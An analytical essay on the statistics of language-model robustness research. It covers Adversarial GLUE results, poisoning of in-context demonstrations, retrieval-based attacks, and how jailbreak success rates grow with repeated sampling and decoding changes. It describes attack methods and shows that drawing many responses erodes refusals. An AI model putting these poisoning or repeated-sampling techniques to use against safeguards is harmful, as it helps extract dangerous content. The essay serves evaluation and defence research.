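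The captions list five runs for every method, but the description of the experiment mentions five rounds of sampling and training only for LM-BFF. It mentions two sets of training examples for iPET and four prompts for PET. On four of the six tasks, iPET's adversarial average and standard deviation are exactly what two runs would give (on SST-2, 96 and 99 correct answers out of 148), and on the other two they are within 0.1 points. The standard error for iPET should therefore be calculated by dividing by √2 rather than √5, which raises it on QQP from 4.4 to 7.0 points.

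PET's six adversarial averages are all consistent with four runs, and the QQP average can't come from five. Combining four models' predictions gives a single accuracy, with no spread. If the published figures are instead averages over four separate models, they don't test whether combining the predictions helps, which matters for the conclusion about several prompts.

### More training runs on the same examples

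LM-BFF's five runs on SST-2 averaged 80 correct answers out of 148, with a standard deviation of just over one answer. This small spread doesn't include the error from using only 148 test examples, because all five runs were tested on the same ones. The binomial standard error for 148 examples is up to 4.1 points, ten times the standard error from training.

Suppose LM-BFF would classify 58% of all attacked reviews of this kind correctly, but the 148 reviews in the test set happen to be harder, and its average accuracy on them is 54%. Five training runs give an estimate close to 54%, and 500 runs would only bring the estimate closer to 54%. The experimenter needs more reviews to get closer to 58%.

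The binomial formula may understate the standard error, because it assumes the examples are independent. Wang and colleagues applied several attacks to each original input, then assigned 10% of the originals and everything made from them to the development split. RTE had 277 originals, so its 81 development examples should come from at most 28 sentence pairs. If a model got either every version of a pair right or every version wrong, the standard error would be about 9 points, compared with 5.5 for 81 independent examples. The split may have worked differently, though, since 81 is about a fifth of the RTE examples, not a tenth.

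Comparisons between methods on the same examples are more reliable than the individual scores, because an unusually hard test set lowers both methods' scores. On SST-2, iPET beats LM-BFF by 11.8 points. If each method had a separate test set of 148 reviews, the standard error of this difference would be 5.7 points. If both were tested on the same 148 reviews, and exactly one method was right on 25% of the reviews, it would be 4.0 points. Comparisons with full fine-tuning don't have this smaller error if its score comes from the other split.

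### Relative drop favours weak models

Classic fine-tuning has the smallest relative drop of all. The last column of this table gives a different measure, explained below.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Relative drop | Share of margin above guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3% | 69% |
| Classic fine-tuning | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1% | 71% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9% | 81% |
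| iPET | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1% | 63% |
| PET | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2% | 63% |

Nookala and colleagues defend relative drop as a measure of how badly clean accuracy predicts accuracy on adversarial inputs, which is useful to know before deploying a model. But a model that always gives the same answer would have a relative drop near zero. Classic fine-tuning comes close to this on RTE, with 56.9% clean accuracy, 53.3% attacked accuracy and a relative drop of only 6.3%. They acknowledge that its low clean accuracy limits its usefulness, yet they describe LM-BFF as less robust, even though LM-BFF has slightly higher average attacked accuracy.

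A fairer measure might subtract the accuracy $g$ that guessing would achieve:

$$\text{share of margin lost}=\frac{\text{clean accuracy}-\text{attacked accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}-g}.$$

Random guessing is right half the time on the four tasks with two classes and a third of the time on MNLI, or 44.4% on average. Measured against this baseline, classic fine-tuning loses more than full fine-tuning. (Its six clean accuracies average 66.7%, not the published 66.2%, and the last column uses the corrected figure.) LM-BFF is still last, and by a larger margin. However, this measure is very noisy when clean accuracy is barely above guessing.

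Random guessing can be too low a baseline. On QQP, always answering "not equivalent" is right for 46 of the 78 development examples, or 59.0%, and none of the few-shot methods scores more than a point above that. PET's 13.1-point lead over LM-BFF on QQP may therefore reflect a preference for the more common answer. That lead accounts for over a third of PET's average lead of 5.9 points across tasks.

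The rest of that lead is probably too large to be training noise, since the standard error of the difference is about one point. But the methods also differ in training length and possibly in the number of labels. LM-BFF trained for 1,000 steps and PET for 250. With eight examples per step and two classes, that is about 62 passes through the training data for LM-BFF and 16 for PET. iPET used two sets of 64 examples per class and may have had twice as many labels. An experimenter would have to keep the number of steps and labels equal to show that unlabelled data or several prompts caused the improvement.

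### Which effects of training-set size survive?

Nookala and colleagues also trained LM-BFF with 16 to 256 examples per class. They report that the relative drop diminishes slightly as the number grows, consistently on both tasks. Here are their attacked accuracies with standard errors instead of standard deviations, and the relative drops that follow from their figures:

| Examples per class | SST-2, attacked | SST-2, relative drop | MNLI-m, attacked | MNLI-m, relative drop |
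|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56.5 ± 2.2 | 39.0% | 49.1 ± 2.1 | 28.9% |
| 32 | 55.3 ± 1.3 | 40.7% | 49.9 ± 1.4 | 33.6% |
| 64 | 54.1 ± 0.4 | 42.4% | 47.1 ± 0.7 | 38.6% |
| 128 | 58.8 ± 1.0 | 37.6% | 51.7 ± 1.5 | 36.0% |
| 256 | 63.1 ± 1.3 | 33.4% | 53.6 ± 0.7 | 35.6% |

The relative drop shrinks on SST-2 but grows on MNLI-m, from 28.9% to 35.6%. Clean accuracy on MNLI-m rose by 14.1 points, from 69.1% to 83.2%, while attacked accuracy rose proportionally less. The rise in clean accuracy has a standard error of 0.9 points, so it is too large to be training noise.

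The evidence that more training examples raise accuracy under attack is weaker. From 16 to 256 examples, this accuracy rises by 6.6 points on SST-2 (standard error 2.6) and 4.5 points on MNLI-m (standard error 2.2). With five runs at each size, the SST-2 gain is barely statistically significant and the MNLI-m gain is not. A straight line fitted to all five training-set sizes gives a gain of 1.7 ± 0.5 points per doubling on SST-2 and 1.1 ± 0.5 on MNLI-m. More examples probably help on SST-2 and may help on MNLI-m. The standard errors reflect only variation between training runs, not the choice of test examples (148 for SST-2 and 121 for MNLI-m).

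The rise from 64 to 256 examples looks more convincing, at 6.5 points on MNLI-m with a standard error of 0.9. But 64 has the lowest attacked accuracy of the five sizes on both tasks, which may be partly bad luck. Elsewhere in the paper, in a comparison of model types, Nookala and colleagues report what appears to be the same experiment (LM-BFF with ALBERT and 64 examples per class), but with an attacked accuracy on MNLI-m of 51.6% instead of 47.1%. That 4.5-point gap is as large as the one between 16 and 256 examples. Measured from 51.6%, the rise to 256 examples is only 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.8.

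### What a fixed set gains and loses

With a fixed set, every model is tested on the same examples, which people have already checked. Wang and colleagues kept an automatically generated example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. The labels are still imperfect, since a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on only 85 to 92% of the remaining examples, depending on the task. A fixed set also requires less computation, because testing a new model takes one model call per example, whereas an attack on a single review can take thousands.

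The main drawback of using Adversarial GLUE is that its attacks were not designed for the model being tested. Most of the automatic examples had to fool three surrogate models, one based on BERT and two on RoBERTa, which may put similar models at a disadvantage. Nookala and colleagues found that BERT-large, trained with LM-BFF on 64 examples per class, correctly classified only 29.9% of the adversarial SST-2 examples, far below the 50% expected from guessing. ALBERT scored 54.1%. Selecting examples that fool BERT could explain part of this gap, but RoBERTa-large scored highest, at 58.8%, even though examples were also selected to fool RoBERTa.

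Training with a new seed doesn't remove this disadvantage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a new BERT-large with a different seed from the surrogate's, and it still got only 33.0% right on SST-2. The adversarial examples therefore exploit weaknesses that BERT models share across training runs.

Wang and colleagues discuss the objection that a model could score well just by making different errors from the surrogates. They reply that ELECTRA, which played no part in building the set, averaged 41.7%, below RoBERTa's 50.2%. This shows that the examples transfer to at least one other kind of model, but not how far ELECTRA's accuracy would fall under an attack fitted to it. A good score on a fixed set is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a poor score is of a weakness.

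Relative drop has another problem here, because it compares ordinary inputs with attacked inputs that were selected for being difficult. Since March 2023, AdvGLUE has offered a version of the development split that includes the original inputs, so experimenters can instead calculate an attack success rate (ASR) for the examples that have an original.

### Three fine-tuning seeds and model size

Nookala and colleagues also found that larger versions of ALBERT did better. On adversarial SST-2, accuracy rose from 34.2% with 12 million parameters to 54.1% with 235 million, a difference of 19.9 points with a standard error of 1.8. On MNLI-m, accuracy under attack also rose, but the relative drop hardly changed (37.3% and 38.6%).

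Five fine-tuning runs don't capture variation from pretraining, because all runs of a given size start from the same pretrained model. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024) examined this variation separately. The team fine-tuned ten sizes of the Pythia language models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, on tasks including spam detection and film reviews. Their main attack used each model's gradients to build a new ten-token ending for every input, whereas Adversarial GLUE is a fixed test set.

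They used three seeds per model to set the starting weights of the classification layer. They also varied the pretraining checkpoint, using copies of the model saved during the last tenth of pretraining. Both changes had a large effect on the ASR, but the checkpoint mattered considerably more. The resulting variation was at least as large as the effect of a tenfold increase in model size. If ALBERT behaves similarly, part of the gain from its larger versions could be due to the particular pretrained models used, and more fine-tuning runs would not reveal this.

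Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, extended the work to six classification tasks and the newer Qwen2.5 models. They plot the median and range across at least three seeds. On film reviews, the median ASR fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% for the largest. On spam, the median was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. They conclude that, without training against attacks, larger models are not consistently more robust.

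A range over three seeds is easy to mistake for a confidence interval. It misses the true median one time in four, because the probability that three independent runs all land on the same side of the median is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. With five runs, this falls to about 6%. The range also widens as runs are added. For normally distributed results, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three runs and 2.3 with five, so a wider range may only mean that an experimenter ran more seeds.

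The seeds in these experiments also capture fewer sources of variation than those in a few-shot experiment. The 2025 study trained each model on 20,000 examples selected with a fixed seed, so the range doesn't include variation from the choice of training data. Each LM-BFF run, by contrast, used a new selection of 64 examples per class. For the one task with generated text, Howe and colleagues plot 95% Wilson intervals instead. These reflect the limited number of requests but not variation in training, so equally wide bands in the two kinds of plot represent different uncertainties.

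## Poisoned examples in the prompt: averaging over random draws

Experimenters can easily test several draws of prompt examples, because each new draw only requires more model calls, whereas fine-tuning on a new draw requires training the model again. Poisoning attacks are a particular reason to test several draws, because the attacker tampers with a collection of labelled examples without knowing which of them the model will see.

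### A poisoned pool

*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies a user who picks five demonstrations at random from a pool of labelled texts. The attacker can alter the texts but not their labels, and doesn't know the queries, the model, the template or the number of demonstrations. In each text, the attacker may replace up to five words with synonyms, replace up to five characters, or add up to five tokens at the end. A greedy search selects the changes that most disturb the internal activations of a model the attacker does have.

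The poisoned examples used against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were built using Llama2-7B. For open models, the main results use examples built using the model under test, which gives the attacker more knowledge than the threat model allows.

He and colleagues poisoned the examples and then ran the test five times with randomly selected demonstrations, so the selection changes between runs while the poison apparently stays the same. They left each model on its default generation settings, so some of the spread may come from randomly sampled answers. The table gives the average accuracy and its standard error, in percent. Emo contains Twitter messages sorted into four emotions, and AG News contains news texts on four topics. In the "random labels" column, the texts are unchanged but their labels are random.

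| Model | Dataset | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | SST-2 | 88.6 ± 1.5 | 82.1 ± 3.2 | 18.5 ± 2.0 | 26.8 ± 1.7 | 20.4 ± 1.7 |
| Llama2-7B | Emo | 73.1 ± 1.3 | 43.6 ± 1.9 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 17.5 ± 1.4 | 12.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama2-7B | AG News | 73.2 ± 2.0 | 57.0 ± 2.6 | 13.6 ± 2.2 | 19.4 ± 1.3 | 11.9 ± 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | SST-2 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 92.5 ± 0.5 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 0.5 |
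| GPT-4 | Emo | 84.9 ± 0.1 | 81.7 ± 0.2 | 80.9 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 78.3 ± 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | AG News | 90.4 ± 0.3 | 87.3 ± 0.3 | 83.2 ± 0.5 | 83.1 ± 0.4 | 84.7 ± 0.5 |

The damage to Llama2-7B is far too large to be explained by the random draw, and it hardly depends on the template. On SST-2, the synonym version left accuracy at 18.5% with the template used to build the poison, and at 17.9% and 18.2% with two others. Random labels did less harm. He and colleagues put the loss at under 7%, which is true of SST-2 but not of Emo, where Llama2-7B lost 29.5 points.

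An accuracy of 18.5% is strangely low for a task with two classes, since a model that ignored the review and always gave the same label would get about half right. The attack has no access to the queries and no obvious way to make the model consistently choose the opposite label. Perhaps the model often generated text that was neither label, which would count as wrong. If so, greedy class selection, which always returns one of the labels, might have produced a much smaller drop in accuracy.

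The standard errors are most useful for small differences. He and colleagues describe GPT-4 as particularly susceptible to character changes. Character changes produced the lowest accuracy on Emo and AG News, but only by 0.2 and 0.1 points, and each difference has a standard error of about 0.6. On the other three datasets, they were the weakest of the three attacks.

### Draws matter without an attacker

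Zhao and colleagues selected ten sets of four film reviews and tested a small GPT-3 model with every order of each set. Changing the order alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In one example with two demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive one first. A bad order can therefore do more harm than the poisoned examples did to GPT-4.

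An order of examples that works well for one model may work badly for another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, 2021) tried all 24 orders of four example reviews on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on GPT2-XL and 51.6% on the next smaller GPT-2 model. The rankings of the 24 orders on GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of only 0.05. Most of the bad prompts made the model strongly favour one label.

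Lu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five sets of demonstrations. On SST-2, GPT2-XL averaged 66.8% with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but its standard deviation was 7.3 points on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences. Both GPT-3 estimates are rough because the model's cost limited the test to two sets with 12 orders each.

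Newer experiments show less variation. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined ten sets of demonstrations with ten orders and tested each combination on 500 inputs, using open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano. Averaged over models and datasets, the standard deviation was 2.3 points when the set changed and 2.0 when the order changed. For GPT-5 nano, changing the order had a slightly larger effect (2.3 points) than changing the set (2.0 points).

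Better models may explain only part of the improvement, because the prompts also differed. In the classification tasks, Li and colleagues used two demonstrations per class, or 8 to 28 in total. In the older experiment, Zhao and colleagues used at most eight in their main results and let the class balance vary, so a prompt could contain four positive reviews and no negative ones.

Some of the remaining 2 points must also come from the limited number of test inputs. Suppose two draws are equally good overall, but on 10% of inputs only one of them gives the right answer. With 500 inputs, the random choice of inputs alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.10/(2 × 500)), or 1 point.

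### Average, worst draw and share of draws

Here are made-up results for five draws, each tested on the same 100 queries with and without an attack:

| Draw | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 86% | 6 |
| 2 | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| 3 | 76% | 68% | 8 |
| 4 | 88% | 66% | 22 |
| 5 | 70% | 56% | 14 |
| Average | 82% | 70% | 12 |

The average attacked accuracy is 70%. An attacker who poisons the pool but can't influence the draw should expect this result, so He and colleagues rightly report the average for such an attacker.

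An attacker who can choose the draw, perhaps by writing a prompt that other people copy, could lower accuracy to 56% by choosing draw 5. That choice would take 12 points off the average even without poison, because draw 5 has a clean accuracy of only 70%, and the poison takes off another 14. The poison lowers accuracy the most in draw 4, by 22 points.

The share of draws in which the attack succeeds matters if a user draws the demonstrations once and keeps the prompt for months. If success means a drop of at least 10 points, the attack succeeds in three of the five draws, or 60%. With a threshold of 20 points the share is 20%, and with 5 points it is 100%. An experimenter should therefore set the threshold before seeing the results. This share differs from the attack success rate (ASR), which is calculated over queries rather than draws.

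The worst possible draw may be worse than the worst of five. If draws are independent and ties are negligible, a sixth draw has a one in six chance of being worse than all five. Papers should therefore report the number of draws tried with any worst-draw result, since an attacker may be able to try thousands.

If a paper reports the average and standard error of five runs, the lowest result must lie between one and four standard errors below the average. It is one standard error below if four runs tie for the lowest result, and four if the other four runs all have the same score. Llama2-7B with random labels on SST-2 averaged 82.1% with a standard error of 3.2 points, so its worst run scored between 69.3% and 78.9%.

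This is the worst draw only if all queries in a run shared the same demonstrations. As with advICL's five draws, the description doesn't specify this, but they probably did, unless the test set was much smaller than the usual 872 reviews. The clean SST-2 result has a standard error of 1.5 points, so individual runs had a standard deviation of about 3.4. If each of 872 reviews had received its own independent draw, the expected standard deviation would be at most 1.1 points.

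The distinction between the average and worst draw is sharper when the attacker controls only part of the pool. He and colleagues found that poisoning 10% of the examples lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 by over 7%. With that share poisoned, 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%, of five-example draws contain no poison, so if the average drop is 7 percentage points, the other 41% must lose about 17 points on average.

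With one draw per run, the number of poisoned draws among the five would vary widely by chance. Even if every poisoned draw lost exactly 17 points, the drop would have a standard deviation of 17 × √(0.41 × 0.59), or 8.4 points, across draws. The standard error of the five-run average would be 3.7 points, more than half the measured effect. The chance that none of the five draws contained any poison would be 7%.

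### The same draws with and without the attack

An experimenter who uses new draws for the attacked runs can't tell whether accuracy fell because of the poison or because the demonstrations were worse to begin with. Sharing the draws means putting the same examples in the same order in both prompts and changing only the poisoned text. The standard error of the average drop over $R$ draws is then

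$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_c^2+s_a^2-2\operatorname{cov}(c,a)}{R}},$$

where $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the standard deviations of clean and attacked accuracy and $\operatorname{cov}(c,a)$ is their covariance, which is positive if draws that do well without the attack also tend to do well under it. In the made-up table, $s_c^2=80$, $s_a^2=122$ and the covariance is 81, so the standard error is 2.8 points. With separate draws the covariance would be zero, and the standard error would be 6.4 points. The same 12-point drop is more than four standard errors from zero in the first case and less than two in the second.

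Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-3 with and without contextual calibration on the same five random draws of demonstrations. For the largest GPT-3 on RTE with four demonstrations, mean accuracy rose from 58.7% to 60.4% with calibration, and the standard deviations were 11.9 and 8.1 points. If the two conditions had used separate draws, the 1.7-point gain would have a standard error of 6.4 points. The correct standard error could be much smaller because the draws were shared, but readers can't calculate it without the difference within each draw, which the table omits.

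Using the same seed in both runs doesn't always produce the same draw. If the attack code uses a random number before the program selects the demonstrations, the selection may change. It is safer to save the selected examples and their order, and load them for every run.

### Separate seeds for tuning and reporting

An experimenter who tries many versions of an attack on the same five draws may end up with one that happens to suit those draws. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) shows how to avoid this. The study poisoned training images so that a newly trained image classifier would misclassify one particular image. A seed determined that image, the wrong class and the training images to poison. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the study tuned its settings with seeds from 1,000,000,000 to 1,111,111,111 and reported results for a separate range,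 from 2,000,000,000 to 2,111,111,111.

The researchers ran every method with the same seeds, so all methods were tested on the same cases, and published the image numbers and class pairs. But they advise others to sample new cases, and more of them if possible, because if everyone develops attacks on the same ten published cases, those cases gradually become a development split.

Suppose an experimenter compares ten equally strong versions of an attack on the same five draws, and chance variation specific to each version has a standard deviation of 5 points per draw. Each version's average score then has a standard error of 2.2 points from this variation, and the best-scoring version will look about 3.4 points stronger than it is. Retesting it on five fresh draws would remove this advantage but not overfitting to the queries, so the final test needs both new draws and new queries.

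Geiping and colleagues based each CIFAR-10 result on ten cases, with eight newly trained networks per case. They averaged the eight networks in each case, then calculated the standard error from the ten averages. In one experiment, the success rate was 32.5% with a standard error of 12.3 points. Treating all 80 networks as independent would have given a standard error of only 5.2 points, because some cases are much easier to attack than others. Similarly, testing five draws on 100 queries each provides only five observations of how the draw affects accuracy.

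### Retrieved demonstrations

Many systems choose demonstrations with a retriever, a program that searches the pool for examples similar to the query, rather than at random. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) compared random selection with three retrievers on LLaMA-2-7B. Of these, BM25 matches words, while SBERT and Instructor compare vectors that represent the meaning of the texts.

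Random selection was repeated with three seeds, while the retrieval results seem to come from single runs. On RTE, which has 277 test pairs, random selection had a clean accuracy of 73.04%. This matches 607 correct answers out of 831 over three runs, but no possible score from a single run. BM25's 71.48% matches 198 correct answers in one run.

One run is enough to determine the clean accuracy in this set-up, because the same query, pool and retriever produce the same demonstrations, and greedy class selection then gives the same answer. The standard deviation over more runs would be practically zero, but this would not show how much the result depends on the labelled data. To measure that, an experimenter would have to change the pool, for example by hiding a random half of it in each run. Repeated runs with the same pool could still reveal variation in the attack if its search is random.

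In one chart, Yu and colleagues average random selection over three seeds and retrieval over the three retrievers, so the two spreads have different meanings. On TREC, an attack that replaces words in the query had an ASR (the relative drop in accuracy) of 50.8% with BM25, 45.6% with SBERT and 70.9% with Instructor. This spread mostly reflects differences between retrievers, so a standard error over the three would not describe any one retriever's performance.

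Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieving demonstrations, rather than selecting them at random, helps when the attacker alters the query but hurts when the attacker alters the demonstrations. Averaged over three query attacks and six datasets, the attack success rate (ASR) was 59.0% with random selection and 54.1% with the Instructor retriever. Under advICL, which alters the demonstrations, retrieval raised the ASR from 24.1% to between 27.7% and 31.5%. But retrieval doesn't hurt under every attack on the demonstrations. In one version of an attack that swaps their labels, it lowered the ASR from 59.8% to between 53.0% and 56.4%.

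Altering the query can also change which demonstrations the retriever finds. If the deployed system would search with the altered query, the experiment should do the same. The clean and attacked prompts may then contain different demonstrations, but that difference is part of the attack's effect.

Retrieval matters even more for a partly poisoned pool. He et al. motivate their attack with a retrieval system in which someone tampers with reviews of a particular brand, but they select demonstrations at random in their experiments. Five demonstrations drawn at random from a pool that is 10% poisoned include 0.5 poisoned examples on average, whereas a retriever given a question about the brand might return five poisoned reviews. The average over random draws could therefore badly understate the damage to answers about the brand and overstate the damage to other answers.

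### A health study with answers near chance

Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, tested poisoned examples on tweets about human metapneumovirus, which causes respiratory infections. The model labelled each tweet positive, negative or neutral after seeing five randomly selected labelled tweets. The attack chose at random between replacing words in these examples with synonyms, inserting a negation and leaving them unchanged. Accuracy rose from 33.35% to 36.86% with poisoning, and 67.4% of the predicted labels changed. Jhuma and Faisal take the changes as evidence that few-shot learning is highly vulnerable to poisoning.

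But two unrelated guesses among three equally likely labels differ 66.7% of the time. According to the method description, a placeholder function also simulated the predictions "for demonstration purposes". If the published results come from that function, they contain no information about the language model or the attack.

The published accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores are all consistent with a test set of 3,253 tweets, of which 3,249 have the reference label "neutral". Always answering "neutral" on such a set would be right 99.9% of the time. The other two classes would have two tweets each, so the reported 100% flip rate for positive tweets would be based on two tweets.

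Each tweet received its own draw, so a single pass through the data averages over many draws. Jhuma and Faisal report no repeated passes, seeds or standard errors, and don't specify whether the clean and poisoned prompts for a tweet used the same five examples. If the examples differed, some labels would have changed even without poison. An experimenter can measure how many by running the clean prompts twice with different draws. If 60% of the labels change between those two runs, a flip rate of 67% under attack is weak evidence of harm. If both prompts use the same examples and the class is chosen greedily, nearly every flip would come from the poison.

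## Greedy decoding of free text against repeated sampling

A model that replies in free text can answer the same request with a refusal, a vague remark or full instructions, so the experimenter has to decide how many responses to look at. Many experiments use a single response from greedy decoding. Others generate dozens of responses to each request and count the attack as successful if any of them is harmful. Papers report both results as an attack success rate (ASR), although the second can be many times the first for the same model and requests.

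Most of the experiments below test harmful requests without demonstrations, but a few-shot prompt that asks for free text raises the same question.

### One token at a time

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling picks each token at random according to its probability. Those probabilities are calculated from the model's token scores after dividing them by a number called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more probable the leading token becomes, until near 0 it is practically certain. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 62% at temperature 2, 73% at 1 and 88% at 0.5. Software can't divide by zero, so it uses greedy decoding when the temperature is set to 0. Two other common settings limit the choice to a fixed number of the most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest group whose probabilities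 reach a given total (top-p).

Even a small chance of departing from the greedy choice at each token adds up over a long response. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, a sampled response of 100 tokens matches the greedy one only about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

The greedy response isn't always typical of the model's responses. Suppose a model starts 40% of its sampled responses with "I" and then refuses. It starts 35% with "Sure" and 25% with "Here", and complies in both cases. Greedy decoding always starts with "I", so the experimenter records a refusal, although 60% of sampled responses comply. If "I" led to compliance and the other two openings led to refusal, the greedy response would comply while most sampled responses refused. The greedy ASR can therefore be higher or lower than the ASR for one sampled response.

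The judge, which may be a person, a small classifier or another language model, then returns either a verdict or a score that the experimenter compares with a threshold.

### From one response to the best of k

Let $p_i$ be the probability that one response to request $i$ succeeds, with the prompt and settings fixed. Each response fails with probability $1-p_i$. If the experimenter generates $k$ responses independently, all of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p_i)^k$. Over $n$ requests, the expected values are

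$$\text{single-response ASR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad \text{best-of-}k\text{ ASR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

"Best" is from the attacker's point of view, since the most harmful response decides the outcome.

Two sets of 100 requests can have the same expected single-response ASR of 2% if every request in the first succeeds with probability 0.02, while in the second two requests always succeed and 98 never do. With 49 responses per request, the first set's expected ASR rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>49</sup>, or about 63%, while the second's stays at 2%. A model with the first pattern will give almost anyone a harmful answer if they keep asking, whereas a model with the second has two specific gaps that its developers could find and close.

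Best-of-k ASR therefore can't be calculated from single-response ASR alone. Putting the average probability into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives the highest best-of-k ASR possible for that average, because the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. For the second set, this would give 63% instead of 2%.

Results for different values of $k$ can be reconciled if the experimenter has kept the individual verdicts. If $c$ of $n$ responses to a request succeeded, the probability that a random selection of $k$ of them contains a success is

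$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two successes in ten responses, this gives 53% for $k=3$. An experimenter with ten responses per request can thus report a best-of-3 ASR to compare with a study that generated only three. It is harder to estimate the ASR for more responses than were generated. A request with a success probability of 0.02 produces no success in 49 responses 37% of the time, so 49 failures don't show that the probability is zero.

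In a few-shot experiment, the chance that at least one response succeeds also depends on whether the responses share their demonstrations. Suppose a request succeeds with probability 0.04 under half of the possible draws of demonstrations and never under the other half. The single-response ASR is then 2% whether or not the responses share a draw. If all 49 responses use the same draw, at least one succeeds 43% of the time on average. If every response gets a new draw, at least one succeeds 63% of the time.

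### A comparison of 392 responses with one

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2023 result from Huang and colleagues for Llama 2 13B Chat. Changing only the decoding settings had an attack success rate (ASR) of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that searches for an altered version of each request. Huang and colleagues concluded that changing the settings was the more effective attack.

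But they had counted success differently for the two attacks. For their own, they generated eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request. They used a scoring model to pick the most promising response, and only that one went to the judge. For GCG, they generated one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, using versions of the request produced during its 500 search steps.

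To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, the later study used the same 100 harmful requests and generated 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. It also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original study had stopped at 1.0.

For Llama 2 13B Chat, the single-response ASR was about 20% under nearly all settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature and when top-k or top-p allowed more tokens. The nearly constant single-response ASR partly contradicts the claim by Huang and colleagues that some decoding settings make a single response more likely to be harmful. The contradiction is weaker for the 7-billion-parameter version, whose single-response ASR rose more clearly with temperature.

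The explanation lies in the success probabilities of individual requests. At low temperatures, most requests either almost always succeed or almost never do. As the temperature rises, many of the likely successes become less likely, while requests that had practically no chance acquire a small one. The average hardly moves, but a small chance counts for a lot over 49 attempts. These invented sets of 100 requests show the effect:

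| Temperature | Success probabilities | Single-response ASR | Best-of-49 ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 requests at 1, 80 at 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 20 at 0.8, 40 at 0.1, 40 at 0 | 20% | 60% |
| High | 20 at 0.6, 80 at 0.1 | 20% | 99.5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues describe the change as an increase in entropy, because the probabilities take more distinct values. The probabilities are less spread out, however, with their standard deviation in the table falling from 0.40 to 0.20. The best-of-49 ASR rises because fewer requests have a probability of zero.

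Sampling many responses to an unaltered request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. In a separate comparison of 17 attacks by Chu and colleagues, the best one had an ASR of 88% on Llama 2 when allowed about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others were below 60%. The baseline, a single response to each unaltered request, had an ASR of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues generated 50 responses to each of the same 160 unaltered requests at temperature 2.0, the ASR was 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap to the best attack means little. They also describe the model as the 7-billion-parameter version in the main text but mention the 13-billion one for these requests in the appendix. Still, an attack that is allowed 50 attempts should have to beat a baseline of 50 responses to the unaltered request.

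### Two conditions for comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the ASRs estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its quantity accurately.

They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. Comparing a best-of-392 ASR with a single-response ASR is the same mistake, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it.

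The names of the measures make the mistake easy to miss. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several attempts succeeds. Others calculate the ASR of each alteration over all requests and report the highest. Suppose an attacker has three alterations and ten requests, and each alteration works on two requests that the others fail on. The first definition gives 60% and the second 20%. The first is appropriate if the attacker can try all three alterations on every request, and the second if the attacker must choose one to use on all of them.

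Comparing ASR between topics would also make sense if the requests on each topic were a random sample of what users really ask. Otherwise, a higher ASR on requests about adult content than on requests about crime may only mean that someone wrote milder requests about adult content.

The second condition can fail because of the requests or because of the judge. The 160 requests by Chu and colleagues include ten about political activities, which the attacks were supposed to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer in breach of OpenAI's policy. The reported ASR was over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the policy text and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several only ask whether the model is able to do something. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence about safety, and so is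 the 83% for repeated sampling, which uses the same requests.

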